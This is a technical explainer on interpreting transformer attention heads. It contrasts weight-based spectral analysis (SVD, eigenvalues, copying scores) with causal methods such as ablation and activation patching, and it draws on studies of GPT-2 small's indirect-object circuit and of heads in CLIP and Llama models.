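# Spectral analysis and causal circuit analysis of attention heads: what each shows and how to combine them

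## Attention heads and the two kinds of evidence about them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Its two main kinds of component are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single token position, and attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model small enough for researchers to test every head, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total.

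Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model's components, such as attention heads, compute. There are two main ways to study an attention head. Researchers can use linear algebra to decompose the head's weights, which are fixed after training, without running the model. This gives spectral evidence, named for the spectrum of singular values or eigenvalues that the decomposition produces. They can also run the model, change something inside it and measure the effect on the output, which gives causal evidence. The two kinds of evidence bear on different questions.

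### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as the sum of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its position, and every layer then adds something to it. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, a study of how language models retrieve information from a context, write the update at position $k$ and layer $l$ as

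$$z_k^{l} = z_k^{l-1} + a_k^{l} + m_k^{l}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. The running vector $z$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalises it and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. When people say that a head "reads from" the stream they mean that it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and when they say that it "writes to" the stream they mean that it adds a vector.

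Much of the current thinking about heads comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), whose paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the implications of this additive structure. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. (The usual textbook description, in which the layer concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, is the same calculation.) The stream also has no privileged basis, which means that rotating it, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason for any single coordinate to be meaningful, and a search for features has to be a search for directions.

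### One head, two matrices

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as the head receives it. The head does two jobs. It works out how much position $i$ should attend to each position $j$ that is not later in the text:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

And it moves information along those links:

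$$h_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Here $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's query, key, value and output weights, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64 in GPT-2 small. The softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive attention weights that sum to one. So the QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what the head adds to the stream at position $i$ from those positions.

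An attention head's two jobs, choosing where to attend and moving information, can be analyzed separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first run records every head's attention pattern $A$, and the second holds the patterns at their recorded values. In the attention-only models they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in choosing where to attend.

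Both matrices are 768 by 768, with 589,824 entries each, but neither can have rank above 64. This is because $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map a 768-dimensional vector to 64 numbers, and $W_O$ maps 64 numbers back to 768. An OV matrix therefore ignores at least 704 of the 768 dimensions of the stream it reads, and everything it writes lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) rely on this in *Talking Heads* to narrow their search for the subspaces through which one head in GPT-2 small passes information to another.

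The formulas omit bias terms and layer normalisation, the rescaling that the model applies before each read. Most of layer normalisation is a fixed linear operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights, but the rescaling factor varies with the input. Many papers call the numbers $A_{ij}$ "attention weights", but "attention pattern" is a safer term because these numbers change with every prompt, unlike the trained weight matrices. Some papers and code libraries multiply vectors from the other side, which swaps what "left" and "right" refer to.

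### Singular values and eigenvalues

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term has rank 1 and consists of a direction $v_k$, a direction $u_k$ and a non-negative strength $\sigma_k$, the singular value. All the $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are all the $u_k$. For an OV matrix, $v_k$ is an input direction and $u_k$ an output direction. The term multiplies the attended token's component along $v_k$ by $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. For a QK matrix, $u_k$ is a query direction, applied to the attending token $x_i$, and $v_k$ is a key direction, applied to the attended token $x_j$. The term adds $\sigma_k (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$ to the attention score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$), so it raises the score when the two tokens' components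 along these directions have the same sign.

If a matrix maps a nonzero vector to a multiple of itself, that multiple is an eigenvalue, and it can be negative or complex. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its directions, but not whether it returns, reverses or replaces what it read. Suppose an OV matrix has a single term, which reads a "France" direction and writes a perpendicular "Paris" direction with strength 1. Its only nonzero singular value is 1, and its eigenvalues are all zero, because no vector comes back as a nonzero multiple of itself. If the term instead reads "France" and writes "minus France", the singular value is still 1, but the matrix has an eigenvalue of −1.

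The practice of reading a head's function from these matrix products goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They took mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign that a head copies tokens. They thought some matrix decomposition would probably summarise heads well, but were not sure which. Later researchers tried candidates including SVD of the QK and OV matrices, which Merullo and colleagues used.

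### The indirect object task

Causal evidence requires a behaviour to measure. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard one for GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The named positions in the prompt are IO, the indirect object (Mary); S1 and S2, the first and second mentions of the subject (John); and END, the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The prompts come from 15 sentence templates, filled at random with single-token names, places and objects.

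The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task, but the two figures probably measure different things. For a completion to count as correct, "Mary" must normally beat every other token, including "the" and "her", whereas the logit difference only compares the two names. The logit difference is therefore the better measure for studying how the model chooses between them.

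A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to heads follow these steps fairly closely.

| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | Active at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | A signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
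| Inhibition heads ("S-inhibition" in the original) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | A signal that lowers the name movers' attention to John |
| Name-mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | The name they attend to |

The roles depend on one another through the residual stream. An inhibition head reads the duplicate signal at S2 and writes to the stream at END. A name mover such as head 9.9 computes its query from that stream, so the change steers its attention away from "John". The inhibition head does not act on "Mary" directly. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The other four classes include backup heads, which replace the name movers when those are removed.

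### Changing the model while it runs

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets a head's output to zero. Gentler versions replace the output with its average over many prompts or its value on another prompt. If ablating head 9.9 makes the logit difference fall sharply, the model depended on that head for this task, at least with the rest of the model left unchanged.

Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and transplants one activation from one run into the other. Variengien and Winsor write the result as $\mathcal{M}(x \mid A \leftarrow A(x'))$, the output on prompt $x$ when component $A$ takes the value it had on prompt $x'$. If $x$ is the example above, $x'$ can be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so that the right answer is "John". If transplanting a single head's output shifts the model's answer from "Mary" towards "John", then that output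 carried information about which name to choose. Choosing $x'$ carefully makes the method precise, because the two runs then differ only in the property under study.

These techniques are older than the IOI work. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces head ablation to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most of them mattered little. Patching grew out of papers by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, that treated a network's computation as a causal graph. Wang and colleagues extended this work by using such interventions to trace a whole circuit for a natural language task, from the logits back to the early layers.

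### Three questions that people confuse

"What does head 9.9 do?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- What can the head do, on any input? The weights address this directly. The spectrum of the OV matrix lists everything the head is able to read and write, and the spectrum of the QK matrix lists the pairs of directions that can draw its attention.
- What does the head do on this input? To find out, one runs the model on the prompt and records the head's attention pattern and its output. This is plain observation, neither spectral nor causal, although it often helps to express the recorded vectors in terms of singular directions.
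- What does the model's output depend on? Only an intervention addresses this directly, and it does so for the prompts and the measure that the experimenter chose.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies SVD to the heads of the image model CLIP, follows the common division of interpretability methods into weight-based and activation-based. The division is useful for some purposes, since weight-based methods need no dataset. But the activation-based category includes both observing a head and intervening on it, and the difference between them matters a great deal.

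Early studies plotted where heads attended and took the plots as explanations of what the model did. As Kadem and Zheng recount, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found the same year that removing the most-attended tokens often changed little. Redundancy is another reason that observing a head doesn't show whether the model needs it. If two heads both copy "Mary" to the output, the model may do nearly as well with only one of them. So a head can do exactly what its weights suggest and still have a small ablation effect.

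Inferring what a head does from what it can do is no safer. An OV matrix may have a strong term for copying names, but the term contributes nothing on a prompt where the head attends elsewhere, or where the attended vector has no component along the term's input direction. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) treat the singular vectors of a QK matrix as "candidate features", which a researcher still has to look for in the model's activations and can then test for an effect on the task.

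An intervention also doesn't show what information a head moved. Ablating duplicate-token head 3.0 can lower the logit difference even though the head writes no name to the output, because later heads use its signal. The size of the drop doesn't show whether that signal was a name, a position or something else.

Elhelo and Geva (2024) addressed all three questions for the same heads in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They used only the weights to score heads in six language models, all much larger than GPT-2 small, on 20 relations such as "country to capital" and "name copying". They multiplied each head's OV matrix by the model's token embeddings on one side and its unembedding on the other, which gives a table of how strongly the head promotes each token for every token it reads. The score is based on how often the right target came near the top. They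 then ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether the heads' actual outputs promoted the same targets.

In Llama-3.1 8B, the weights predicted behaviour closely for name copying, with a correlation of 0.95. For "word to last letter", the correlation was 0.67 when Elhelo and Geva forced each head to attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when the heads could also attend to the rest of the prompt. They take the drop as a sign that some heads switch to a different operation depending on context, and they saw occasional larger drops in the Pythia models and GPT-2 xl. How well the weights predict behaviour therefore varies a lot between operations, even within one model.

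Finally, they removed heads and measured the effect on tasks that depend on the relation. In one set of results, accuracy on name copying fell from 1.00 to 0.24 when they removed the heads that scored highest for it, and stayed at 1.00 when they removed random heads. This is good evidence that the weight-based score identifies heads the model depends on. But they removed the heads cumulatively, many at a time, so the result supports a claim about the group, and any single head might be dispensable.

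## Decomposing a head's weights and reading its function

Reading a head's function from its weights takes four steps. A researcher prepares the head's two matrices, decomposes them, labels the resulting directions, and checks that the directions and labels aren't artifacts of the method. The preparation involves no interpretation, but a mistake there changes every direction the decomposition produces.

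### Preparing the matrices

A model file stores a head's query, key, value and output weights separately, but the head's behaviour doesn't determine them separately. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $R$, and replace $W_V$ by $RW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_OR^{-1}$. The product stays the same,

$$(W_O R^{-1})(R W_V) = W_O W_V,$$

so the altered model gives the same output on every input. Yet the singular values of $W_V$ on its own can now be almost anything. The query and key weights of GPT-2 have the same freedom. The first step is therefore to multiply the factors and analyse only the products, $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$.

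These products are large but have low rank, which allows some shortcuts. The matrices $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, because if $ABx = \lambda x$ then $BA(Bx) = \lambda(Bx)$. So the eigenvalues of the 768-by-768 matrix $W_{OV} = W_OW_V$ are those of the 64-by-64 matrix $W_VW_O$, plus zeros. The singular values of $AB$ and $BA$ can differ, however. Elhage and colleagues corrected one diagram in their 2021 paper because their software applied a similar shortcut to the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Factoring $W_O = Q_1T_1$ and $W_V^\top = Q_2T_2$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, gives a small matrix $T_1T_2^\top$ with the same nonzero singular values as $W_{OV}$. Multiplying its left singular vectors by $Q_1$ and its right singular vectors by $Q_2$ gives those of $W_{OV}$.

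Next comes layer normalisation. Before a head reads the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. For any weight matrix $W$ that reads the result,

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{s(x)}\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\,x + W\beta,$$

where $P$ is the fixed matrix that subtracts the mean. One can therefore replace $W$ by $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P$ and treat $W\beta$ as part of the bias. *From Weights to Concepts* folds the learned parameters into the neighbouring matrices in this way for CLIP. The step matters because the gains stretch some coordinates more than others, and an SVD of the unfolded matrix finds different directions.

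The factor $1/s(x)$ stays outside the weight matrices because it varies with the input. In the OV calculation, it scales everything the head writes from a given token without changing the mix of directions. In the QK calculation (leaving biases aside), the attending token's factor multiplies all of its scores, which makes its attention sharper or flatter. Each attended token's factor multiplies only that token's score, so it can change which token scores highest.

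Biases are easy to deal with in the OV matrix. Attention weights sum to one, so a value bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends, and one can set that constant aside. In the attention score the bias terms multiply out as

$$(W_Qx_i + b_Q)^\top(W_Kx_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + b_Q^\top W_K\,x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top b_K.$$

The last two terms are the same for every attended token $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The second term remains and gives some tokens a higher score regardless of the attending token, so a researcher who decomposes $W_{QK}$ alone will miss that preference.

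*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) moves the biases into the token vectors as part of ACC++, a method for tracing circuits. $W_Q$ maps 768 dimensions to 64, so if it has full rank, its pseudoinverse $W_Q^{+}$ satisfies $W_QW_Q^{+} = I$. The residual-stream vector $c_Q = W_Q^{+}b_Q$ then satisfies $W_Qc_Q = b_Q$. With a vector $c_K$ defined the same way for the keys, the whole score becomes $(x_i + c_Q)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + c_K)$. An earlier version of the method appended a coordinate equal to 1 to every token vector, which also works but makes the code more complicated.

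Position is harder. GPT-2 adds position information to the stream at the start, so each head has a single QK matrix for every pair of positions. Many later models, including Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, use rotary position encoding instead. The model rotates each query and key vector by angles proportional to the token's position before it compares them. If $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score (again without biases) is

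$$(\mathcal{R}_iW_Qx_i)^\top(\mathcal{R}_jW_Kx_j) = x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top\,\mathcal{R}_{j-i}\,W_K\,x_j.$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, so the head has a different query-key product, with its own SVD, for each distance.

ACC++ folds the rotation into the tokens as well. Define $M_i = W_Q^{+}\mathcal{R}_iW_Q$ and $N_j = W_K^{+}\mathcal{R}_jW_K$. Applying $M_i$ to a token in the residual stream and then multiplying by $W_Q$ gives the same result as multiplying by $W_Q$ first and rotating afterwards, because $W_QM_i = \mathcal{R}_iW_Q$. With biases included, the score is

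$$\big[M_i(x_i + c_Q)\big]^\top W_{QK}\,\big[N_j(x_j + c_K)\big],$$

with one fixed $W_{QK}$, and so one SVD, per head. The derivation needs $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank, and the numerical results are reliable only if neither matrix is close to losing rank. Franco and colleagues checked this with the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. It was below 1000 for all the query and key matrices in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually far below.

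The algebra is exact, but it only moves the dependence on position from the matrix to the tokens. After the rotation, a feature that lines up with a key direction at one position may not line up with it at another. ACC++ can account for this because it works on actual prompts, where the positions are known. Someone who works from the weights alone has no positions to use, and the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is exact only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself. Some of the rotation angles grow very slowly with distance, so the plain product may still describe a head well for nearby tokens, but one would have to check this for each head. OV matrices don't have this problem because the rotation doesn't apply to the values.

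### Eigenvalues against singular values

With the matrices ready, there is a choice of what to decompose and how. One can decompose $W_{OV}$ as it stands, which describes a map from the residual stream to itself. Or one can first translate it into tokens:

$$M = W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E,$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding. Each entry of $M$ gives how much the head would raise one token's logit if it attended fully to another token, and if the stream at that token held nothing but its embedding. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has around 2.5 billion entries, so people have to summarise it.

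A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show what the summaries capture. Let the first be "Mary" and the second "John", with a column for the token that the head reads and a row for the token whose logit it changes. Here are three possible heads:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad N = \begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When head $C$ attends to "Mary", it adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and when it attends to "John", it adds 1 to the logit of "John". Head $S$ raises the logit of the other name, adding 1 to "John" when it attends to "Mary" and 2 to "Mary" when it attends to "John". Head $N$ lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to.

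| Matrix | Behaviour | Singular values | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Copies | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| $S$ | Swaps | 2, 1 | 1.41, −1.41 | 0 |
| $N$ | Suppresses | 2, 1 | −2, −1 | −1 |

The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $M^\top M$, and that product has 4 and 1 on its diagonal in all three cases. A list of singular values therefore can't tell a head that copies names from one that suppresses them. The eigenvalues can, and a common way to condense them into one number is the copying score:

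$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The ratio runs from −1 to 1. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, so their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. The denominator uses the eigenvalues' absolute values.

The SVD does contain the missing information, but in its vectors. In $C$, the term of strength 2 reads "Mary" and writes "Mary". In $S$ it reads "John" and writes "Mary", and in $N$ it reads "Mary" and writes "minus Mary". The connection with eigenvalues is exact, because the sum of the eigenvalues of any square matrix equals the sum of its diagonal entries, and

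$$\sum_i \lambda_i = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot v_k).$$

The numerator of the copying score sums the strengths of the singular terms, each weighted by how closely its output direction agrees with its input direction. For the three heads, the sums are 3, 0 and −3.

In token space, an eigenvector with a positive real eigenvalue is a weighted set of tokens that raises its own logits. More accurately, it is usually two sets, such as singular and plural words, because eigenvectors usually have both positive and negative entries. A word from either set raises the logits of its own set and lowers those of the other. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so its score should be near zero.

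Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a one-layer model without MLPs and found that 10 of its 12 heads were significantly copying. A manual search of the largest entries in the expanded matrices agreed with this. They also tried other definitions of copying, such as how positive the diagonal is and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. All of these supported the same conclusion, which is partly expected because the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum.

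They then used the score to test a theory about a two-layer model. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. If the theory was right, an induction head's OV matrix should copy, and its QK matrix should match identical tokens (once a head in the first layer has passed each token's identity one position forward). Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the positive extreme for both. The researchers chose these heads for their strong connection to the first-layer head, but I don't think this made the test circular, because a strong connection could as easily have produced negative eigenvalues.

 

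The score also measures copying only roughly. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. They treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

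Eigenvalues are useful for checking whether a head writes the same feature it reads. But many heads read one feature and write another, or match a query feature with a different key feature, as when a pronoun attends to a name. The SVD suits these heads better because each of its terms has separate directions for reading and writing, or for the query and the key.

### Labelling directions with the vocabulary

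The simplest way to interpret a singular direction, which is a list of 768 numbers, is to compare it with the vocabulary. For an output direction $u_k$ of an OV matrix, $W_Uu_k$ gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the head promotes when it writes along $u_k$. For an input direction $v_k$, $W_E^\top v_k$ measures how well each token's embedding lines up with it. Multiplying by $W_E^\top$ also gives token lists for the query and key directions of a QK matrix. If the top tokens have something in common, the direction is labelled with what they share.

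A label of this kind describes one rank-1 term, which writes along the same output direction whatever token it reads. Suppose a term's top input tokens are "France", "Egypt" and "Japan" and its top output tokens are "Paris", "Cairo" and "Tokyo". Each country then promotes all three capitals in the same proportions, so the term doesn't map each country to its own capital. A head needs many terms working together to do that, and no single term's label will reveal the mapping.

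For this reason some researchers look at the whole token-by-token matrix $M$. Dar and colleagues proposed reading off its largest entries. Elhelo and Geva point out two drawbacks. Tokens with long embedding vectors get large entries whatever the head does, and the largest entries may all come from a few source tokens, in which case they describe the head's effect on only those. Their alternative starts by finding the tokens that the head acts on most strongly, using the ratio

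$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}\,e_t\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert},$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. Only then do they list the top targets for those tokens. The choice makes a large difference: in GPT-2 xl, the two methods produced sets with an average overlap (shared items divided by all items) of 0.01.

GPT-4o was then given the resulting lists and asked to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and for 60% to 96% of those in the middle and upper layers. One operation found this way, which nobody had listed beforehand, extends a period of time, from "day" to "month" and from "month" to "year". Human raters judged that the pipeline worked reasonably well.

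### Scoring heads for a chosen relation

The work with GPT-4o starts from a head and asks what it does. Elhelo and Geva also went the other way, starting from a relation and scoring every head in the model for it. They collected pairs of single tokens $(s, t)$ for each relation $R$, such as (France, Paris), and computed

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top-}k\,(W_U W_{OV}\,e_s)\,\big].$$

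A head's score for a relation $R$ is the share of pairs in the dataset $D_R$ for which the right target is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens. Copying is tested with stricter values of $k$, 1 and 3. Negating the vector of token scores gives a suppression score, so the method can also find heads that suppress "Paris" when the input is "France".

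They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose after comparing the trained heads with randomly initialised ones. A head that ranked 50,000 tokens at random would put the right one in the top ten 0.02% of the time, so 15% is far above chance. But it is a fairly lenient standard for describing what a head does, since a head can miss 85% of the pairs and still qualify.

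The correlation with what heads do on short prompts varied by relation. In Llama-3.1 8B, when each head could attend only to the word itself, the correlation was 0.85 for "country to capital" and 0.90 for "word to antonym", but only 0.46 for "product by company" and 0.44 for "work to location". Letting the heads attend to the rest of the prompt hardly changed these weak correlations, so context doesn't explain them. A possible reason is that the company's name isn't readily available in the product's token embedding, and the model has to assemble the information in earlier layers before any head can use it.

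In the removal test, Elhelo and Geva zeroed the outputs of up to 150 heads in most models and 250 in Llama-3.1 70B, and they also measured the damage to control tasks. One set of results includes these accuracies:

| Relation | All heads present | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
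| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

For capitals, the model lost the ability completely and did no worse on the control tasks. For comparatives, the same procedure lowered performance on the control tasks by 0.29, so those heads must have other functions as well. This fits another of the paper's findings, that one head often implements several relations, especially in smaller models.

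The scores also reflect the architecture. The Llama-3.1 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value weights, and heads in a group often implemented the same or similar relations. This is expected because heads with the same value weights read the same subspace of the residual stream and differ only in what they write from it.

### Labels from concepts and from text

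Labeling a direction with tokens is crude, since the direction might stand for something that no single token names. *From Weights to Concepts* used a better set of labels, phrases from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts. This was possible because CLIP maps images and captions into a shared space, where a direction from the image side can be compared with the embedding of any phrase. The study covered the last four layers of a version of CLIP with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. It decomposed each head's OV matrix into 64 singular terms and matched the output directions against the phrases.

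Labeling each direction with its nearest phrases worked poorly. If a direction stands for a red apple and the dictionary has only "red" and "apple", the label may include only one of them and lose half the meaning. The study therefore expresses each direction as a sum of a few phrases with non-negative weights. Its algorithm picks the phrase closest to the direction, subtracts what that phrase explains, and picks the next phrase to fit the remainder, with a bonus for phrases similar to those already picked. It recomputes the weights after every step.

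When each direction was labeled with five phrases, the labels for the strongest term of head 23.8 were "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases. The strongest term of head 22.7 was about winter, and one term of head 20.4 was about pairs of things, with labels including "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". The idea of pairs would be hard to convey with a list of tokens.

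The study measured the labels' coherence, which a language model rated from 1 to 5, and their fidelity, the cosine similarity between the original direction and the weighted sum of phrases. Choosing the nearest phrases gave coherent labels but reconstructed the direction badly. The standard algorithm, which has no bonus for similar phrases, reconstructed it better but gave less coherent labels. The new algorithm came close to the better of these two methods on each measure, although none of the three reconstructed every direction fully, even with 50 phrases. When the researchers replaced the singular vectors in the last layer with their reconstructions, classification accuracy barely fell on several image datasets, so those tasks don't seem to need the information the phrases leave out.

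A stronger test used the labels to decide what to edit. In the Waterbirds dataset, photographs show birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, and CLIP tends to classify the birds by background. The researchers had a language model pick out the singular terms whose labels concerned backgrounds, then set those terms' singular values to zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of terms at random slightly lowered accuracy, to 72.0% overall and 45.1% on the worst group. An earlier method that removes whole heads reached 81.8% and 68.0%, so most of the gain did not require decomposing the heads.

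Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling the terms by their relevance to a task improved accuracy on three image datasets by at most 1.0 percentage point, and suppressing terms about nudity and violence improved retrieval for unsafe queries by only 0.2 and 1.5 points. A model trained for safety did much better on those queries. The labels are evidently good enough to find background features in CLIP's last layers, but editing with them doesn't reliably control a concept throughout the model.

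Language models have no shared space of this kind, and Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, took their labels from text instead. They describe a head as a channel with gates. For information to pass from token $j$ to token $i$, the two tokens have to activate the query and key directions of the same QK term, and token $j$ has to activate at least one input direction of the OV matrix. The output directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so the length of what the head writes for a fully attended token is

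$$\lVert W_{OV}\,x_j\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(v_k\cdot x_j)^2}.$$

The input directions and singular values alone determine this length, while the output directions determine where in the stream the vector goes.

To label a direction, they collected passages in which the model's hidden state had a large component along it and asked a language model to describe what the passages shared. They then tested how well the description predicted which passages activate the direction, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Random predictions would score 0.143. They did this for the top three query, key and OV input directions of all 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B.

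In head 11.25, for example, the second query direction was labeled as words about cultural and religious festivals, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the second key direction as months, holidays and seasonal events, with a score of 1.00. The top OV input directions related to Christmas and Halloween. In a text that mentions Halloween and then a pumpkin, the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and setting the second singular value of the QK matrix to zero weakened that attention. But the head's first query direction responds to phrases of the form "from" plus a place. A study that began with holiday prompts would probably have called this a Halloween head and missed its response to those phrases.

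The channel view can also describe heads in general. Cho and colleagues measured how much information 800 words carry by inserting each into 150 queries and recording how far it moved the model's answers from the average. Words that carried more information tended to have larger components along the heads' top key directions and OV input directions. Heads therefore seem built to draw more on specific words such as "Newton" than on vague ones such as "he". Cho and colleagues also compared heads by the distance between their top QK directions, but this distance was only weakly related to how similar the heads' attention patterns were.

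This method takes its directions from the weights but its labels from running the model on a body of text, so different text could produce different labels. It also computes the QK directions from the plain product of query and key weights, which omits the rotary encoding that Llama models use. The caveat above about distance therefore applies to the labels for those directions.

### Checking the decomposition

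Some features of an SVD are conventions of the algorithm and say nothing about the head. The sign of each pair of vectors is one. Since

$$\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top = \sigma_k\,(-u_k)(-v_k)^\top,$$

software may return either version. One should therefore look at both ends of every token list, the highest scores and the lowest, and flip the two vectors of a term only together. Since a QK term raises the attention score whenever the two tokens' components share a sign, it can hold two matching rules that have little to do with each other. Cho and colleagues accordingly report labels for negative directions as well as positive ones.

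Near-equal singular values cause more trouble. If two singular values are exactly equal, one can rotate the two input directions within the plane they span, rotate the output directions to match, and get another valid SVD of the same matrix. Only the plane is determined. If the values are merely close, the vectors are unique but fragile. Compare these two versions of a copying head:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.01&0\\0&1.99\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&0.01\\0.01&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

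The two matrices have the same singular values, 2.01 and 1.99, and behave almost identically on every input. The singular directions of the first are "Mary" and "John". Those of the second are "Mary plus John" and "Mary minus John", which a researcher would label as something like "names" and "which name". The second matrix's off-diagonal entries of 0.01 change the directions this much because the singular values are nearly equal. If the singular values were 2 and 1, the same entries would turn the directions by only about half a degree.

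How much a disturbance to the weights mixes neighbouring singular directions depends on the gap between their singular values, compared with the size of the disturbance. In a real head the gaps can be small. If 64 values fell from 10 to 0.6 by a constant ratio, each would be only about 4% below the one before. The gaps are easier to see in a plot of only the first 64 values, because on a logarithmic scale the drop to nearly zero after the 64th makes the others look equal. Adding a little noise to the weights and repeating the SVD also helps show which directions mix. The subspace spanned by those directions is still well defined, so it is safer to describe that subspace than to label its vectors one by one.

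Labels need a separate check, because people and language models are good at finding themes in lists. Cho and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that automatic labelling produces plausible descriptions even for random features. To argue that singular directions are meaningful, they therefore rely on the directions' role in the weights and on ablations, such as the one in head 11.25, rather than on their high F1 scores. Many of the directions also scored zero, perhaps because they represent something more abstract than the wording of a passage.

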